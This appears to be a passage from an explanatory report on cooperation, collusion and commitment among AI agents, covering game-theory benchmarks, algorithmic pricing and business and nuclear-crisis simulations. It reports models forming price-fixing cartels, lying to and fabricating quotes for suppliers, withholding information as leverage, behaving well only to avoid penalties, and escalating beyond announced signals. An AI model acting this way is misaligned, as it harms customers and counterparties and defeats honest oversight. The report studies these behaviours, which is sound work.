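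GPT-5.1 also graded the 1,816 stories for realism and fit with the intended game. The researchers kept the 1,535 that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. A program confirmed that the payoffs of all but five were in the right order. Two members of the team sorted 30 stories into games from the text alone and agreed with each other on 26. These checks suggest that the stories describe the intended games, although they may share GPT-5.1's habits because it wrote and graded them all.

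The stories cover the prisoner's dilemma (490 stories), chicken (379), the stag hunt (317), pure coordination (180) and the battle of the sexes (141). The battle of the sexes is a coordination game in which each player prefers a different option, like two firms that need a common standard but each favour their own. The other 28 stories use a game with no conflict, to check that models understand the task.

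Each of 15 models chose an action for each player without knowing what it had chosen for the other. In 61% of cases, the models chose the pair of actions with the highest total payoff, which Cobben and colleagues counted as socially best. The table gives the percentage for each model and game, leaving out the stories without conflict, where every model scored at least 96%.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coordination | Battle of the sexes | All |
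|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 70 | 91 | 68 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 84 | 78 | 44 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 90 | 72 | 92 | 66 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 88 | 72 | 66 | 45 | 76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 71 | 79 | 73 | 37 | 72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 | 89 | 39 | 81 | 48 | 67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 89 | 55 | 84 | 54 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 31 | 81 | 40 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 85 | 89 | 57 | 63 |
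| GPT-5 Nano | 49 | 66 | 64 | 85 | 23 | 59 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 36 | 85 | 67 | 40 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 79 | 31 | 92 | 57 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 87 | 26 | 85 | 50 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 20 | 88 | 50 | 35 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 | 44 | 38 | 50 | 28 | 33 |
| **Average** | 47 | 77 | 57 | 80 | 47 | 61 |

The models differed most in the prisoner's dilemma. They did better in chicken, probably because the crash is so bad. More capable models didn't score consistently higher overall. The stag hunt results show a failure of coordination. GPT-5.2, which was choosing for both players, picked the joint project for both in 31% of these stories and the safe option for both in 42%. In nearly all the rest, it sent one player into the joint project alone.

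In the coordination stories, some of the success came from picking whichever option was listed first. When the researchers showed the options in random order, with the payoffs as numbers, scores fell by about 10 points on average.

These scores come from models paired with themselves. When Cobben and colleagues combined one model's choices with another's, the average score fell by about 6 points, and the most cooperative models lost the most. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 44 points in the prisoner's dilemma because its partners often defected while it cooperated.

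The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* argues that developers might not build agents that always cooperate, because they also have financial reasons to build agents that are hard to exploit. A company whose agent cooperated with everyone would lose out whenever the agent met a defector.

### Remedies that backfire

Cobben and colleagues also tried five remedies on six models by adding a passage to each story. In three, the other player sent a message about its plans, signed a contract binding itself to an action, or offered a payment. In the other two, both players had agreed to penalties, or a mediator recommended an action. All five raised the average score from its initial 62%, with contracts adding only 3 points and the mediator adding 31.

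In chicken, however, contracts raised the rate of crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Each player was assured that the other would swerve. A player who expects that gets 4 by going straight and 3 by swerving, so both often went straight. An assurance suited to a stag hunt can therefore cause crashes in chicken. These results don't show that binding contracts are dangerous, because a real contract would have forced the other player to swerve and made a crash impossible.

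The mediator may also have succeeded simply because the models followed good advice. The added passage recommended the cooperative action to each player as the best balance of the organisation's interests and wider stability. A mediator who didn't already know the best outcome, or whom the players didn't trust, might achieve much less.

### Stories and tables

The same models often behaved differently when they saw the payoffs as numbers. Adding numbers to the stories for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken lowered the average rate of socially best choices by 10.6 percentage points and raised the rate of equilibrium play by 7.7 points. Given only a payoff table, the models played mutual defection, the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, 91% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation fell from 98% with the stories to zero with the tables.

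A table raised some scores. The models' average score in pure coordination rose by 18 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast's score in chicken rose from 54% to 92%. But Llama 3.3 70B's score in the stag hunt fell from 84% to 22%, although the joint project is an equilibrium there too.

So Claude Opus 4.5 has no single strategy for the prisoner's dilemma. One explanation is that the story and the table are different games. In a story about patients who may not understand the risks of a drug trial, a doctor's choice affects the patients as well as the other doctor. A model that cares about patients could cooperate in the story and defect in the table, where its choice affects only points, without being inconsistent. Another explanation is that a payoff table looks like a textbook exercise, where the usual answer is to defect.

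The stories with numbers help distinguish these explanations because they keep the patients. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made much the same choices with or without numbers in the story. Both its players defected in only 9% of the original stories but in every table without a story, which fits the first explanation. The GPT-5 models' scores fell by 15 to 30 points when numbers were added to an unchanged story, which fits the second explanation better.

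Another limitation is that the models were advising someone else. An agent acting for itself, with tools and a task to finish, may choose differently.

### Newer models

All 15 models in the benchmark date from late 2025 or earlier. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models payoffs without a story and told them to maximise their own points. Every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Models given the same instruction in an earlier benchmark, CoopEval, did so too.

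Five of the models also played other games. In the stag hunt, they mostly chose the joint project. In a version of chicken whose mixed equilibrium has each player swerve 90% of the time, they mostly swerved. So these models can apparently find an equilibrium, including a good one when the game has one. But they were told to maximise their points, and the result is weak evidence of how they would behave without that instruction.

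*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026), which compares people with models from five families, points the other way. When players changed partners between rounds, which is close to meeting once, people cooperated 28.5% of the time. The Qwen model cooperated every time, the Gemma model 88% of the time, and the Phi model 50%. The models and the instructions both matter, so neither study shows that language models in general are selfish or generous.

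### Best for whom?

Which outcome is "socially best" depends on whose payoffs go into the sum and how large they are. In the chicken table, the robots get 6 in total if both swerve and 5 if only one does. If going straight past a robot that swerves were worth 6 instead of 4, the total with one robot swerving would rise to 7. That outcome would then be "socially best", even though the robot that swerves would get only 1.

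To check how much this affects their results, Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs 1,000 times while keeping each player's ranking of the outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also kept the payoff for mutual cooperation above the average of the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone. The best outcome never changed in that game, the stag hunt or the two coordination games. In chicken, it changed in 67% of the draws, which lowered the models' overall scores by 8 points on average but hardly affected the models' ranking.

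Leaving people outside the game out of the sum is a more serious problem. Kundu and colleagues include a game in which two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5. If both charge $5, each earns 5. If one drops to $4 while the other stays at $5, the first earns 6 and the other earns 2. The only stable outcome is for both to charge $2 and earn 2 each. "Cooperation" in this game means that both sellers keep the price at $5, at the customers' expense.

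A benchmark that adds up only the players' payoffs would reward a model for overcharging customers who aren't players. In many of the stories that Cobben and colleagues used, cooperation also protects outsiders, such as voters or patients, but the score doesn't count the benefit to them. A developer who trains agents to score well on such a measure should therefore check whether it leaves out people affected by the agents' choices.

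### Help that costs nothing

Agents can fail to cooperate even when the payoffs give them no reason to defect. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work together for 20 rounds. Each copy held some pieces of information and needed four particular pieces to finish a task. Agents could send pieces without penalty and keep their own copies. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. To do this, each agent only had to ask for the pieces it needed, send the pieces others asked for, and submit finished work.

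A program that followed this plan completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models, general capability didn't predict the result.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out whether the models were unable or unwilling to cooperate. When the system answered every request truthfully, o3 reached 95% of the best possible result, so it was able to do the task. When the system made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. In 39% of its written thoughts, o3 considered holding information back or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip".

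The separation is imperfect. Automating the requests should have made the task easier, but o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%, so it apparently shared less. The claim that withholding gained the agents nothing is also a little too strong. Sending a piece never directly changed the sender's revenue, but over 20 rounds an agent might hope to trade a piece for something it needed, which would explain the talk of bargaining. Such bargaining would still go against the instructions, and it worked badly even for the agents that tried it.

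The best remedy depended on the cause. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Spelling out the three-step plan doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped some models, perhaps by making the work seem less competitive, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%. These models are from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. An operator can still use the method to test whether a team of agents needs incentives or clearer instructions.

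### People who face AI users

AI can also change how people treat each other, even if no AI system is a player. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had people in groups of four play two games for money. None of the people in the main comparison could use AI. Some learned that nobody in their group could use it, and others learned that some members might use it.

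The first game was a four-person prisoner's dilemma. Each person had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. A token kept was worth 1 to its owner, and a token contributed was worth 0.4 to every member, or 1.6 in all. Each person got 32 if everyone contributed everything and 20 if no one contributed, but each earned more by keeping their own tokens. People who thought others might use AI contributed 7.39 tokens on average, 22% less than the 9.53 contributed by the rest.

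The second game was a stag hunt for four. Each person had 20 hours, and an hour kept was worth 1. Each member received 1.6 from the joint project for every hour given by whoever gave least. If all four gave 20 hours, each got 32, but anyone who gave 20 while another gave none got nothing. If everyone is known to give either all 20 hours or none, a member should give 20 only if they are at least 62.5% sure that all three others will. If the others' choices are independent, that means being about 85% sure of each one, so small doubts about each person can be enough to make the project fail.

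In the second game, people who thought others might use AI gave 10.4 hours, 18% less than the 12.62 hours the rest gave. They also felt less close to the other members and expected less effort from them. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected AI to help, because it might show people that full effort was the best equilibrium.

Their doubts were reasonable. When the researchers asked two chatbots for advice on the second game 100 times each, ChatGPT recommended giving nothing 81 times and Gemini recommended giving everything 95 times. A player who knows that a partner might consult AI therefore still can't predict what the partner will do. If effort falls because of this uncertainty, giving everyone the same advice might restore effort in the stag hunt, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to keep one's tokens in the first game.

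Each condition had only about 80 people, and the fall in contributions was barely statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The people in Bonn also played each game once and never saw anyone else's choice, so they could rely only on their expectations. The effect may shrink once people can watch what others do. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026), which studies groups of people and AI agents, concludes that cooperation depends on how the members behave rather than on whether they are human.

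## When does repeated dealing lead to cooperation, and when to collusion?

Two agents that share a line every day have a reason to cooperate that strangers don't have, because each can respond tomorrow to what the other does today. The same incentive, described by the same mathematics, can keep three sellers from undercutting one another, at their customers' expense.

### The value of another round

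Suppose the agents on the shared line play their prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In every round, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each round, they play another with probability d. Both use a strategy called grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every round after that.

An agent that defects gains 1 in that round, getting 3 instead of 2. It then loses 1 in each later round, when both agents defect and it gets 1 instead of 2. It should cooperate if it expects at least one more round. If d is the chance of another round after each one, the expected number of further rounds is d/(1 − d), so d has to be at least one half. If d is 0.8, the agent expects four more rounds and would lose 4 to gain 1. If d is 0.3, it expects only 0.43 more rounds, so it defects. For other payoffs,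 the lowest d at which it should cooperate is the gain from defecting once, divided by the difference between the payoffs from defecting alone and from mutual defection. Here that is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half.

The threat in grim trigger is credible because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

Always defecting is an equilibrium too, however likely another round is, so the repeated game resembles a stag hunt. When d is exactly one half, an agent should cooperate only if it is certain that the other is playing grim trigger. If it thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect every time, it should cooperate only if d is at least two thirds. The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette surveyed experiments with people in 2018 and found that this kind of doubt affects how they play. People cooperate more as another round becomes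 more likely, but often fail to cooperate when the chance is only just high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

### A known last round

If both agents know that they will play exactly ten rounds, the argument for cooperating fails. Nothing follows the tenth round, so both defect in it. Their choices in the ninth round therefore can't affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. By the same reasoning, they would defect in every round even if they knew there would be a thousand.

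People often cooperate anyway, as Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did over their hundred rounds. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom and colleagues showed in 1982 that this can be rational if each player knows their own type but not the other's. Suppose an agent thinks its partner either always defects or is a copier, which cooperates first and then repeats whatever the agent did last. Over ten rounds with a copier, cooperating in all but the last round earns 9 more than always defecting. With a defector, cooperating once loses 1. The agent should therefore try cooperating if the chance of a copier is at least one in ten. In the full model, even a selfish partner may imitate a copier until near the end.

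### Too many equilibria

Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it also makes many other outcomes possible. Suppose B defects in every third round while A always cooperates, and each switches to permanent defection if the other breaks this pattern. A averages 1.33 a round and B averages 2.33. A accepts this because defecting would leave it with only 1 a round afterwards. The arrangement is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least about 83%.

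The general result for repeated games is the folk theorem. Any average payoffs that the players could achieve together can result from some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone and another round is likely enough. The theorem rules out very little. An analyst who knows the payoffs and the chance of another round can tell whether two agents could sustain cooperation, but not whether they will or how they would divide the gains.

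### Tit-for-tat, mistakes and extortion

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them all against each other to see which strategies did well in practice. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, won both the first tournament and a larger second one. It can never outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won because it did fairly well with almost every program, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores, but it would have come last if all the other programs had always defected.

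Tit-for-tat works badly when agents make mistakes. Suppose both agents use it and A defects once by accident. B retaliates in the next round, A retaliates in the round after, and they keep taking turns defecting, so each averages 1.5 instead of 2. A second accident may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. If an accident is as likely to turn defection into cooperation as cooperation into defection, the long-run average is 1.5 no matter how rare accidents are. Under grim trigger, a single accidental defection ends cooperation permanently.

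Later researchers found strategies that recover from mistakes. A generous version of tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, and doing so once is enough to end a cycle of retaliation. Another strategy repeats its last move after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both switch back to cooperating. But a constant defector can exploit this strategy every other round.

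In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can also use the repeated game for extortion. Suppose B never cooperates after A has defected, and cooperates 80% of the time after A has cooperated. Cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 in the current round but raises it by 1.6 on average in the next. In a long match, A therefore does best by always cooperating, which gives A an average of 1.6 per round and B 2.2. But two extortioners who play each other soon end up defecting for good. And when Christian Hilbe and colleagues had people play against programs in 2014, many people refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate programs, which earned less than the generous ones.

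### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round matches of many two-player games with each other and with simple scripted strategies. The models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, which reward self-interest, and worse in games that required coordination.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 8 a round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 10 and its partner scored nothing. GPT-4 behaved much like a player using grim trigger. If its partner defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the match, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It scored 10 a round this way instead of 8, because its scripted partner kept cooperating. Against a partner that defected in return, it would have scored 5. When the researchers told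 GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it became more forgiving.

In the battle of the sexes, two players can do well by taking turns getting their preferred option. GPT-4 didn't adapt to a partner that alternated, although it could predict the partner's moves when asked. It made better choices when asked for the prediction first. In the 2025 journal version of the study, this prompting also helped GPT-4 coordinate with people.

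These models are old, and later results vary widely. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated more as the rounds went on, and that some GPT-4o players cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Chinese. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different providers and generations have become more alike in competitive play but still differ in cooperation. In the CoopEval benchmark, repetition produced less cooperation when partners changed.

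Communication doesn't guarantee cooperation either. When Anthropic let agents communicate during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

### How a cartel holds together

Suppose three sellers with equal costs charge the same high price and split a profit of 12 a day, so each gets 4. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so a seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 12 for one day. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Undercutting therefore earns 12 in total, while keeping the price high earns 4 for each day the market lasts. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable if the sellers expect the market to last at least three days, counting today. This is the case when, after each day, the chance of another is at least two thirds.

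With n sellers, each gets 1/n of the profit from a high price, so they will keep the price high only if they expect to trade for at least n days. The chance of another day must then be at least 1 − 1/n, or seven eighths for eight sellers. The sellers are again using grim trigger, with "cooperate" meaning "keep the price high".

A cartel also has to notice cheating. If the other two sellers take two days to respond, the cheat collects 12 on both days, and the chance of another day must be at least 82% instead of 67% for the cartel to hold. Public price lists help customers compare prices, but they also help a cartel catch a cheat. Software can shorten the delay to minutes, and it lets sellers change prices so often that another round is nearly certain.

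### Algorithms that learned to charge more

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested whether software would find such strategies without help. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. Two programs set prices for competing products. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. Their profits usually ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

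The programs had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own, and then both gradually went back to the high price. This response is more forgiving than grim trigger, but it takes away the profit from cheating in much the same way. Collusion weakened with more sellers, as the theory suggests, but persisted with three or four. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which seemed to make the result less worrying for real shops.

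Language models removed that obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents had no pricing training, but they soon charged more than sellers would if they were competing. Small changes to the instructions affected their prices. When the prompt reminded the agents that undercutting a rival usually sells more, prices stayed closer to the competitive level but were still above it. The agents' written plans expressed concern about starting price wars.

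### High prices without threats

US law has long fought price-fixing by banning secret deals between sellers. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains why this approach works poorly against learning algorithms, which can keep prices high without any deal for a regulator to find. Regulators could instead look for threats, and ban programs that punish a rival for cutting its price.

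*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and colleagues, proves that this wouldn't be enough. For example, suppose two sellers, A and B, can charge any whole number from 1 to 10, their goods cost them nothing, and one customer a day buys from the cheaper seller. Undercutting would normally push both prices down to 1 or 2. But suppose B picks its price at random each day, charging 10 with 60% probability and 5 otherwise, whatever A does. A learns from experience which price pays best. Charging 9 earns it 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 a day on average, and undercutting both of B's prices earns at most 4, so A settles on 9. B then makes a sale whenever it charges 5, which earns it 2 a day on average.

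Both sellers do better than they would by competing, and the customer pays 7.40 on average. Neither threatens the other, since B ignores A's prices and A only looks for its own best price. B has no reason to charge 8 every day, because A would learn to charge 7. The theorem covers any first seller whose algorithm earns at least as much in the long run as the best single price would have. If the second seller then earns at least as much as it would by pricing randomly, prices end up well above the competitive level.

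### Agents that fix prices

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on pricing games with three to eight agents. Every agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and had the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

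Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because competing sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same price. To tell the difference, we need to know how far the price stayed above 10, which Anthropic's article doesn't report. It also omits the number of rounds, so we can't check whether eight sellers had enough future profit at stake to make a cartel stable.

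Another explanation is that the agents are similar. Copies of one model often act alike, and they might all keep prices high because none of them considers undercutting the others, rather than because the threat of retaliation deters them. Customers would pay the same either way, but the remedy would be different. Mixing models from several developers might make the agents less alike, but a cartel that relies on retaliation could survive that change.

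### A year of vending machines

Andon Labs, a startup, tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena, Futurism reported in February 2026. According to Claude World, an unofficial retelling of the company's findings, the model recruited all three of its competitors, and the cartel charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The model also lied to suppliers. It falsely told one that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount.

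The agents' instructions probably encouraged some of this. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the agents were told all but the most profitable would be shut down. If only an agent's rank matters, a cartel that raises every member's profit equally helps none of them, so each has an extra reason to join one and cheat the other members.

In July 2026, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it charged $2.14. If customers always buy from the cheapest seller and would otherwise split evenly among the three, undercutting by one cent nearly triples Sol's profit, from $0.65 a bottle on a third of the sales to $0.64 a bottle on all of them, for as long as the others keep charging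 $2.15.

TechFeed reports that a round between these models ended with balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. One round isn't enough to show that betrayal is profitable. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine, so an agent couldn't use anything it might know about how another model tends to behave.

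### Removing the training

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic explained that it had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, so it left the training out for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no instances of the deception or power-seeking that earlier Claude models had shown, but Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often. After agreeing to one, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and it frequently threatened a price war against agents that abandoned the agreed price. Anderson writes that the misbehaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed the training, which is right about the deception but overstates the change in price-fixing. A cartel needs only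 agents that want future profits and can respond to each other's prices, so it isn't surprising that price-fixing was harder to remove than deception.

Opus 4.8 also did much worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic attributes the lost income to the missing training. Andon Labs suggests another cause. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more often and may have forgotten more. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. We therefore can't use this comparison to measure how much profit Opus 4.8 lost by being honest.

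When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty. In one case it reasoned that raising prices together was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on grounds of ethics and integrity. An agent that refuses only to avoid a penalty may collude once it concludes that nobody is checking.

In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive bargaining had returned after the earlier improvement in honesty. Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

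Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that July, describes it as the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) nevertheless reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and broke truces. Both findings can be true, because a model can behave well across a broad range of conversations and badly in a contest for profit. But the Opus 5 card has no section on Vending-Bench, while the cards for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all discuss Andon Labs' tests. Anderson notes that the Arena is almost the only test in any system card that involves several agents, so the omission matters.

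### From simulated markets to real ones

*Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, objects that Vending-Bench is obviously a test. The review compares lying to a simulated supplier with lying in the board game Diplomacy, where deception is part of the game. Its author would maximise profit in the simulation. On this view, a model that plays ruthlessly may only have understood the rules. Andon Labs agrees that Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation and could have used this to excuse its behaviour.

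The instructions weaken the evidence further. In at least one version of the test, the model was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and few employers would give a manager that instruction and mean it literally. But a company might well give a pricing agent a profit target without mentioning competition law. The tests are a reasonable guide to what could happen in that case, but they don't show how often it would happen.

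Simulated markets also leave out much of what makes real cartels fragile. New sellers can enter a real market. If the chance of another round is 0.8, the formula allows a cartel of at most five equal sellers, so a sixth would break it up. Real sellers also have different costs and disagree about the best price. But simulations can also understate how easily real sellers collude, because real customers may be loyal or may not notice a small price cut, which reduces the gain from cheating.

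There is evidence from a real market for simpler software. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing algorithms around 2017. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose by more than a quarter if both adopted an algorithm, but didn't rise if only one did. Margins showed no such increase at stations without a local competitor, which suggests that the software softened competition rather than just predicting demand better. But the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing which stations had adopted algorithms, and couldn't see whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

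## When do threats, promises and contracts change what agents do?

A threat or promise is credible, and so worth believing, if the agent that made it would still want to keep it when the time came. A seller in a cartel can credibly threaten a price war because future trade gives it a reason to start one. Agents that deal with each other only once have no such reason. An agent can also make a threat or promise credible by binding itself in advance, or two agents can sign a contract that a third party enforces.

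### The advantage of having fewer options

In the discount game from the first section, the buyer gets 1 and the seller gets 2 at the list price. With a discount, the buyer gets 2 and the seller gets 1. If the seller walks away, both get 0, so the seller's threat to do so isn't credible. The buyer therefore asks for the discount and gets it.

The seller can do better if it moves before the buyer arrives. It can hand the sale to a simple program that accepts only the list price, and let the buyer see this. The buyer would now get 0 by asking for a discount and 1 by paying the list price, so it pays the list price. The seller gets 2 instead of 1 because it can no longer accept a discount. Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment central to the theory of bargaining in 1960, arguing that a player can gain by giving up options.

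The buyer has to know about the program, or it will ask for a discount and both will get nothing. But it doesn't have to be certain that the seller is bound. If it thinks the seller is bound with probability p, it expects 2(1 − p) from asking, so it pays the list price whenever p is above one half. The same calculation applies to a seller that isn't bound but might be stubborn enough to walk away at a loss, so a reputation for being irrational can help a seller.

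Commitment is also risky when the other player has private information. Suppose one buyer in five can't afford the list price. A seller committed to that price loses those sales and averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is still more than the 1 it gets by giving everyone a discount. If more than half of buyers couldn't afford the list price, the seller would do better to stay flexible.

A binding promise can help both sides. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a trust game in which player 1 has already put $1 into player 2's business and can invest another $4. The business multiplies the investment by four, and player 2 either splits the proceeds or keeps them, without knowing whether player 1 invested the extra $4. If player 1 did, each gets $10 when player 2 splits, while player 1 gets $0 and player 2 gets $20 when player 2 keeps everything. If player 1 didn't, player 1 gets $6 and player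 2 gets $2 when player 2 splits, and each gets $4 when it doesn't. Player 2 gets more by keeping the money in either case, so player 1 doesn't invest the extra $4 and each gets $4. If player 2 could bind itself to splitting, player 1 would get $10 by investing and $6 by holding back, so it would invest and each would get $10.

### Moving first

A player who commits first, and whose commitment the other player can see, is called a Stackelberg leader, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms in this position in 1934. Suppose two firms rent out computing capacity that costs them nothing to provide, and the price per unit is 12 minus the total number of units they offer. If they choose at the same time, each offers 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm commits to 6 units first, the other's best response is to offer 3. The price falls to 3, the leader earns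 18 and the follower earns 9.

Once the follower has chosen 3 units, the leader would rather cut back to 4.5 and earn 20.25. A follower who expected this would offer more than 3, so the leader gains only if it can't change its quantity later. A leader can also commit to a probability, as the principal did when she announced that she would check 21% of jobs. She was a Stackelberg leader, and the agent's best response was to be honest.

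Leading doesn't always help. In matching pennies, a player who commits to heads loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who commits to cooperating gets 0, because defecting is still dominant for the other player. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that leadership can't resolve social dilemmas, their term for games in which each player's self-interest hurts the group. Their conclusion holds for the prisoner's dilemma but is too broad, since player 2's commitment resolves their own trust game.

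### When both sides bind themselves

Commitment is most dangerous in chicken, the game between two warehouse robots that meet in a narrow aisle. If one robot visibly locks its steering, the other has to swerve, and the first gets a payoff of 4. But if both lock their steering before either notices that the other has done so, they crash.

If robots with unlocked steering swerve when they meet, the decision whether to lock has the same payoffs as the original game. Each robot gets 3 if neither locks and −6 if both do, and if only one locks, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The robots still face a game of chicken, only earlier, and now they have a reason to hurry because the first to lock wins. Each may therefore lock its steering before it knows anything about the other. A robot could instead commit to going straight unless the other has already locked its steering, but then it needs a reliable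 way to inspect the other robot.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Schelling developed much of this theory with nuclear weapons in mind. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

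On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action that didn't have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Each option had a score that the models couldn't see. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run to 40.

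GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's matched 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Part of the pattern may come from how matches were measured. An action counted as a match if its score was within 50 points of the signal's. Most conventional options are only 10 points apart, so announcing limited sanctions and then launching air strikes counted as a match. Most nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so going one step beyond the signal usually counted as a mismatch.

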